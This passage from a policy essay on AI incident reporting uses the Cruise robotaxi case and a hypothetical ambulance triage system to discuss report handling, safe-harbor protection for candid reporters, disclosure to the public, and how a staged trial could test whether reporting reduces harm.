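These fines add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024). The suspension probably hurt the company more than any of the fines, because it stopped driverless service in California. Cruise soon halted driverless service elsewhere and laid off many staff.

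Quinn Emanuel concluded that employees had not intended to mislead regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting news stories that said Cruise's car had caused the crash. It had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cruise later accepting responsibility for a charge that includes the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation.

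Whatever the intent, many people could have corrected the record but apparently assumed that the video or a colleague would do it. Cruise had a written plan for incidents, but staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". A form with a direct question about whether the car moved after the first impact might have helped. The regulator should also receive the original recordings, since NHTSA found the omission only by comparing Cruise's account with the video. The ambulance centre should likewise send the call audio and the class the software originally assigned with its written report.

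### What happens after a report arrives

NHTSA could examine a video of one serious crash closely. The FDA receives about 1.3 million manufacturer reports a year, judging by the BMJ study. If each took five minutes to read, the FDA would need more than 60 full-time readers, before following up on any of them. Software can sort reports and look for clusters, but this will work poorly if one company describes a fault as a "delay" and another calls the same fault a "display issue".

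Reports can also fail to reach the agency that needs them. California's motor vehicle department could suspend Cruise's permit, but it heard about the dragging in a conversation with a federal agency. If an ambulance service and a hospital use the same AI model, the ambulance regulator might receive a warning that the hospital regulator needs. The agency that receives a report should have to forward it to the others, just as the provider should have to warn its other customers.

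Whoever reads the reports must also be able to demand a repair. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require outside investigation of incidents or make developers routinely share the lessons across the industry. It recommends requiring developers to plan a fix for each failure and having someone check that they made the changes. Without that check, the ambulance provider could file an honest report about the regional phrase and still leave the fault in place for months.

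### Should candid reporters have legal protection?

A candid report may record exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Supporters of legal protection worry that companies will leave important facts out of their reports. Suppose the ambulance provider's draft report mentions two similar complaints in March. Other centres need to know this, because it suggests that the fault is older than Friday's update. A lawyer preparing for a claim by the dead man's family would probably want to delete it. Companies can also avoid creating such evidence by not looking for faults. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have known that a model wrote the Philadelphia tip until the company looked and reported it. If disclosure brings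 mainly lawsuits and bad publicity, the next company may decide not to look.

GovAI therefore recommends trialing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for candid, early reports. American aviation has long had a similar but limited arrangement for individual pilots.

But victims have a strong claim to use these reports in court. The man's family may not know that software ranked his call, so the report could be their only way of learning why he waited. Liability compensates victims and gives the provider a reason to prevent more harm. The man never agreed to take part in a learning exercise, and it was the provider that chose to sell the software. If everything in a report became unusable in court, a company could put its most damaging evidence there to keep the family from using it.

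The Cruise case partly supports both sides. Staff were afraid of blame, and one executive told a colleague, "we are under siege". But they were mainly afraid of headlines, which no safe harbour can prevent. The company was also fined for leaving out information, which a protection for honest reporters would not have covered.

A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but not the facts it describes. A court could not treat the provider's written analysis as an admission of fault, but the family could still obtain the call audio, the logs and any internal emails from March. The provider would lose the protection if its report was knowingly false or unjustifiably late, or if it kept a system with a dangerous fault in service. Call-takers and engineers would need separate protection from their employers.

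This line will sometimes be hard to draw. If an engineer first explains the fault in an interview for the report, the family may need that explanation to prove negligence. The family should be able to question the engineer under oath, although that will make some engineers more guarded.

Prosecutors can also reward cooperation without giving immunity. In Cruise's case, they gave the company credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and sharing some privileged documents. But Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning that the government had opened an investigation. Companies would have a better reason to report early if prosecutors reduced penalties more for those that come forward before learning of an investigation.

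### Who should read the reports?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles withheld all the records it found when someone requested its files on the crash, citing an exemption for licensing investigations, according to MuckRock's *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)*. Much of what the public knows comes from the law firm's report, which Cruise released five days before the deadline for filing a copy with the utilities commission.

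Secrecy can be justified while an investigation is under way or a security hole remains open. It is harder to justify for years, or for everyone. Different readers need different parts of the ambulance report:

- The regulator needs all of it, including the recordings.
- Other centres need only the short urgent notice, without the caller's name.
- The patient or family should hear what happened in their own case, even if they have not asked.
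- The public should eventually learn which product failed, what went wrong, how long the company took to find and report it, and whether the repair worked.

If a regulator published only incident counts, a company that found 80 of its 100 incidents would look worse than one that found ten. The regulator could also publish the results of the planted-error tests, so that readers could see how hard each company was looking for incidents.

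### Does reporting reduce harm?

The case for reporting depends on whether it prevents harm, which is much harder to measure than the number of reports. In India, reports of device-related adverse events rose markedly after new rules took effect in 2017, according to *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India*. The national programme received more than 1,931 reports from July 2015 to October 2019, about two-thirds of them serious. The programme also introduced easier ways to report, so the rules alone may not explain the rise, and the figures don't show whether patients became safer.

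The number of reports can even move in the opposite direction from harm. Suppose devices seriously injure 100 people a year and doctors report 20% of the cases. If a new law reduces injuries to 80 and raises the share reported to 50%, reports double from 20 to 40.

Flying has become much safer since NASA began collecting confidential reports, but aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also improved over those decades. A simple before-and-after comparison of accident counts cannot separate the effect of the reports from the effects of these other improvements.

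Individual cases make it plausible that reports prevent harm, but they cannot show how often reporting works or how much harm it prevents. If United's warning about the approach to Washington had reached TWA's pilots in 1974, it might well have saved 92 lives. Everhart and colleagues write that the device database often informs the FDA's safety actions despite late reports. Cruise recalled the systems in 950 vehicles a month after the dragging, but by then journalists had exposed the incident and regulators had the video, so a recall might have followed whatever Cruise had written.

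A stronger test would introduce reporting in stages and compare places that have it with similar places that do not. Suppose 40 ambulance centres agree to share fault reports, and a lottery decides which 20 start this year and which 20 next year. If each centre normally has 50 dangerous delays a year, each group would have about 1,000. If sharing reports prevented a fifth of the delays, the early group would have about 800. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large between otherwise similar groups. Real centres differ, though, so researchers should also compare each centre with its own previous year.

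They would have to count the delays from ambulance and hospital records, because the early group would file more reports. Urgent warnings would have to go to all 40 centres from the start, so the trial could measure only the benefit of sharing routine reports.
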